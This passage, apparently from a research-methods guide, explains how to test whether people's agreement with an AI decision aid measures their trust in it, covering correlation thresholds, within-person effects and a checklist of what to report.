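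Before collecting data, the team decides to accept agreement as a measure of trust only if people's agreement rates and average trust ratings have a correlation of at least 0.5. Even a correlation of 0.5 would leave three-quarters of the variance in agreement unrelated to reported trust. If the correlation is 0.30 in a sample of 350 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.20 to 0.39. Because the whole interval is below 0.5, the agreement rate fails the test, even though people who trust the aid more tend to agree with it more. The team also compares agreement on odd- and even-numbered questions to estimate how much of the shortfall is due to noise in the agreement rate.

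A high correlation could also count against the measure. Suppose agreement correlates with reported trust at 0.55, but the share of first answers that matched the aid correlates with it just as strongly, and the switch fraction hardly at all. People may trust the aid because it often confirms what they already think. Their agreement would then predict their trust without showing any willingness to follow the aid.

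The multilevel model tests whether agreement can track changes in a person's trust during a session. If the coefficient for momentary trust is close to zero and has a narrow confidence interval, a rise in someone's switching does not indicate that their trust has risen. This could be true even if agreement distinguishes well between people who trust the aid and people who do not.

If agreement passes these tests, the result applies only to novices answering science questions with this aid. A team that wants to use agreement to measure doctors' trust in a diagnostic system would have to repeat the study with doctors.

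### What to report

- The definition of trust, the exact wording and timing of each trust question, and the reliability of the scores.
- How the researchers chose the cases, and how accurate people were without the aid.
- The aid's accuracy, and when its errors occurred.
- What participants could gain or lose.
- The number of people, cases per person and initial disagreements per person.
- Agreement before and after the advice, and the switch fraction for right and wrong advice, with the denominator of each.
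- The correlation between people, with its confidence interval, and separately the effect of changes in trust within a person.
- Any difference in behaviour when people did not answer first or did not rate their trust repeatedly.
- Which tests and thresholds the researchers chose before they saw the data.
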